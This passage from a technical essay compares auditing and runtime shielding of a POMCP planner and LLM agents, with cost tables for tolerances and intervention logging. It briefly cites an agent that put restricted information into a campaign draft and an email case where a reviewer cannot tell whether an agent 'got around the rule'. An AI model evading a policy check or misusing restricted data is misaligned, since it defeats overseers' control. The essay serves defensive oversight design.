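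The record also has to contain the relevant facts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) shows that leaving one required field out of a log can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if the velocity regulation trace had left out the robot's position, a reader could not have told why the robot drove slowly in the shortest subsegment.

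Further analysis of a record cannot recover facts missing from it. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes an agent whose proposed new authorization rule passes every check on stored requests. But if two deployments would have produced the same record and need different decisions, nobody can tell from the record which decision is right. A simulated trace has the same limit when the simulator's collision table is wrong.

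False alarms can take a long time to review and can lead to bad repairs. The tiger trace at c = 40 contained 1,058 violations, and reading them all at two minutes each would take 35 hours. In the velocity problem, a false alarm led the expert to revise the template in a way that allowed a confidence the expert had earlier ruled out.

POMCP always has a simulator, so an engineer can audit simulated runs before the robot moves. Recording 100 such runs of velocity regulation takes about 17 minutes. The usual objection to audits, that they come too late, applies only to records of real behaviour.

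### Repairing the planner and blocking its actions

The results that Mazzi and colleagues published in 2023 allow a comparison between shielding a faulty planner and repairing it. Repair here means restoring the proper c or, in rocksample, raising the number of simulations from 2,048 to 16,384. The last column gives the share of the return lost to the fault that the shield recovered:

| Problem | Faulty planner | Faulty planner with shield | Repaired planner, no shield | Repaired planner with shield | Share of loss recovered by the shield |
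|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, c = 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 100% |
| Battery, c = 5 | 30.29 | 42.52 | 46.79 | 48.82 | 74% |
| Rocksample, 2,048 simulations | 8.83 | 10.25 | 13.01 | 13.14 | 34% |
| Velocity regulation, c = 50 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 24.72 | 26.05 | 4% |

Blocking works as well as repair only in the tiger problem, where the rules cover every action. In velocity regulation, almost all of the loss remains because the shield has no rule for slow or medium speed.

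Repairing the planner by changing c takes no extra computing time, but repairing it with more simulations in rocksample raises the time per run from 2.1 to 14.3 seconds. The weak planner with the shield needs only 2.4 seconds. If the robot cannot wait, a shielded planner with a return of 10.25 may be the best option.

The comparison also favors repair, because the researchers had planted the faults and knew how to remove them. An engineer who is shown 171 reckless fast moves does not know whether the cause is c, too few simulations or an error in the program. To find out, the engineer can rerun the planner from a flagged belief under several settings. One decision in velocity regulation takes about 0.3 seconds, so 100 repetitions take about half a minute per setting. If the reckless choice disappears when c rises, c was probably too low.

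A shield can still help after a planner has been repaired, because even a correctly set planner makes occasional mistakes that the shield can catch. The well-tuned planners in battery and velocity regulation gained 1 to 2 points from a shield, although the gain in velocity regulation may be due to chance.

### Faults that a shield hides

In tiger, the shielded planner earns 3.70 at every value of c. With c at 40, the shield intervened 647 times, which shows that the planner was not working perfectly, but someone who watched only the returns would not notice the problem.

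A hidden fault can reappear when the problem changes. Suppose the agent's hearing accuracy drops from 85% to 65% and the engineer keeps the old shield. The best policy is now to listen until one side leads by five roars. At a lead of four, the agent is 92% confident, and with the usual tolerance of 0.10 the shield permits both listening and opening the door. This again leaves the choice to the planner, which may well open the door too early with c at 40.

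Good outcomes can also hide problems that have not yet caused harm. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He et al., 2026) audited an online retailer's marketing agent over four weeks. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of its workflows ended in a policy violation. But the residual risk, a measure of how often policy violations remained unresolved, was 0.61. One kind of violation was a campaign draft that had incorporated restricted information but that the agent had not yet sent. The audit judged each action in light of earlier steps, and much of the risk was not visible in the final action alone.

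To log interventions, the engineer needs to run the second, unshielded search mentioned earlier and record its result without carrying it out. Recording each removal does not help, because in tiger the shield removes two of the three actions at every step, even when the planner is correct. Running the second search for one decision in 20 adds about 5% to the computing time and would still reveal about 32 of the 647 interventions.

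An intervention log cannot replace an audit either. In battery at c = 5, the audit flagged 322 decisions but the shield intervened only 155 times. The published results do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that correcting an early decision prevents later violations in the same run.

### Why one tolerance suits the two uses badly

The best tolerance depends on what missed risky decisions and false alarms cost, and these costs differ between an audit and a shield.

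Take an invented trace with 100 violations, of which 20 are risky and 80 are harmless. Missing a risky decision costs 20 in either use. Flagging a harmless decision costs 1 in an audit, where someone spends a minute reading about it, and 10 in a shield, where the robot loses time on a delivery. If risky decisions tend to lie further from the rule, the totals might look like this:

| Tolerance | Risky decisions missed | Harmless decisions flagged or blocked | Total cost in an audit | Total cost in a shield |
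|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 31 | 51 | 330 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 14 | 94 | 220 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 145 | 190 |
| 0.20 | 13 | 1 | 261 | 270 |

The best tolerance is 0.05 for the audit and 0.15 for the shield, so a compromise of 0.10 is best for neither. Using the audit's tolerance in the shield raises the cost from 190 to 330, and using the shield's tolerance in the audit raises it from 51 to 145.

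More generally, if F is how bad a false alarm is and M is how bad it is to miss a risky decision, a violation is worth acting on when the chance that it is risky exceeds F/(F + M). This threshold is about 5% for the audit and 33% for the shield. Of the trace's 20 decisions at distances between 0.05 and 0.10, 3 (15%) are risky, so decisions in this range are worth reviewing in the audit but not worth blocking with the shield.

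The shield sometimes needs the stricter tolerance too. If a missed risky action could injure someone and carried a penalty of 200 instead of 20, the shield's best tolerance would also be 0.05. An audit can use a looser tolerance when all the risky decisions come from one fault, because a few clear examples are enough to find it. At 0.20, the auditor would read about seven risky decisions and only one harmless one.

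In the tiger problem, Mazzi and colleagues used a stricter tolerance for the audit than for the shield, but they did not derive either from costs. In velocity regulation, they used 0.10 for both.

Changing the tolerance only trades missed violations for false blocks, or the reverse. Ray applies a classical result in statistics to show that, for a single decision with fixed information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. Getting below that rate requires better information. In velocity regulation, for example, the program could use the calculated collision risk as well as the distance from the rule.

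Tests on language-model agents show that stricter settings can sharply increase false blocks. In *Parallax* (2026), a safety system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 of 50 at its strictest. However, an agent can complete fewer tasks overall and still complete more of them safely. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) added layers of protection to an agent one at a time, which raised the share of runs without a detected policy failure from 46.7% to 100% and lowered task completion from 75.1% to 66.2%. The share of runs that were both safe and useful still rose from 21.8% to 63.0%, because many of the earlier successes had been unsafe.

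### Unfamiliar beliefs and actions without rules

A shield must permit or block an action for every belief, including beliefs unlike any in the trace that produced its rule. Mazzi and colleagues give this as one reason for having a tolerance, but the tolerance helps only with beliefs just outside the rule. If an unfamiliar belief satisfies a badly written condition, the shield permits the action just as it would if the robot were nearly certain of light obstruction.

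An audit with the same rule also misses this case, but an auditor can add a separate check that lists beliefs far from any in the original trace. Most of the listed beliefs will be harmless, which matters little if someone just reads the list. Blocking every unfamiliar belief would stop the robot whenever it encountered something new.

Actions that no rule covers need a similar approach. In the 2020 workshop paper, the template for slow driving mostly flagged medium-speed moves. In an audit, this raised a useful question about how much risk is acceptable at medium speed. In a shield, the untested template would have forced the robot to slow down whenever it flagged a move.

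Replaying old records under a new rule is an easy way to test the rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compares several policies this way on the same recorded behaviour. But a recorded agent cannot react to a block. Ray shows that once blocking changes what an agent does next, records made without blocking may not predict how well the shield will work. In rocksample, for example, a replay would show which unsafe samples a shield stops, but not that the planner then ignores some rocks instead of checking them.

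Computing time matters more for a shield than for an audit because the agent has to wait for each check. XPOMCP's checks are fast enough for shielding. The audit by Cong and colleagues used a language model and took a median of 0.43 seconds per action, with 5% of checks taking 1.9 seconds or more. The median delay would more than double the time of a velocity regulation decision, but it hardly matters in an overnight audit. At $0.0028 per action, checking a million actions costs $2,800 for either auditing or shielding, although an auditor can save money by checking only a sample.

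### Who answers for a wrong rule

Suppose a shield forbids fast driving, the planner selects medium speed, and the robot hits someone. The expert wrote the template, the solver computed the threshold from a trace, an engineer set the tolerance, and the planner selected from the remaining actions. The shield applied those earlier choices without anyone reviewing the case. In an audit, a named person reads the flagged decision and decides what to change.

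The people who write and approve a shield's rules are therefore responsible for situations they have not seen. Each rule should have an owner with the authority to suspend it. The log should record the belief, the version of the rule, the tolerance, the permitted actions and the action taken, so that an investigator can reconstruct the decision.

Nian and colleagues argue that judging an incident soundly afterward also requires the surrounding context and a record protected against later changes. In one of their examples, a policy check blocks the first version of an agent's email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. A reviewer who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the rule. A shield is well placed to keep records with this context because it checks each action before it happens. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking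 actions in advance and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Combining the two

The published numbers for velocity regulation suggest an order of work:

1. Audit the planner in simulation. With c at 50, 100 runs contain 171 flagged decisions, enough to show that something is wrong. The tolerance should suit the cost of reading.
2. Repair what can be repaired. Rerunning the planner from flagged beliefs points to c, and restoring it to 103 raises the return from 0.7 to 24.7. A new audit then flags two decisions.
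3. Shield what remains. The engineer should fit a new rule to the repaired planner, because the old one reflects the faulty planner's recklessness. The shield also needs its own tolerance and a direct limit on collision risk.
4. Log the interventions, with an occasional unshielded search to find out what the planner would have done. The well-tuned planner had seven interventions in 3,500 decisions. A jump to 50 would suggest that the planner, the map or the sensors had changed.
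5. Audit again, including the actions that the shield permitted, since a log of interventions cannot reveal a rule that is too loose.

If a faulty planner is already driving a real robot among people, the shield should come first, even a crude one that allows only slow driving. The audit and repair can follow while the shield is in place.

The later audits need some unshielded data. A shielded tiger agent opens a door only at a confidence of about 0.97, whatever the value of c, so a rule fitted to its trace would describe the shield rather than the planner. Similarly, Brorholt et al. keep updating their shield from new data, so their agent has to explore beyond the actions that the shield allows, which puts learning in conflict with safety. With POMCP, the engineer can avoid this conflict by switching off the shield only in the simulator.

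No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this procedure, or to have compared an audit followed by repairs with a shield that uses the same rules on the same system. Ray comes close by pairing tests on fixed data with reruns in which blocking can change the agent's behaviour, but does not examine repair. Zhao and colleagues compare checks made before, during and after a run, but their benchmark scores only detection, without blocking any actions. On one set of coding runs, a detector's AUC was 0.742 after a quarter of each run and 0.804 on the finished record, a moderate improvement. On a set of customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70 at any stage, so these methods would be weak for auditing and even less suitable for shielding.
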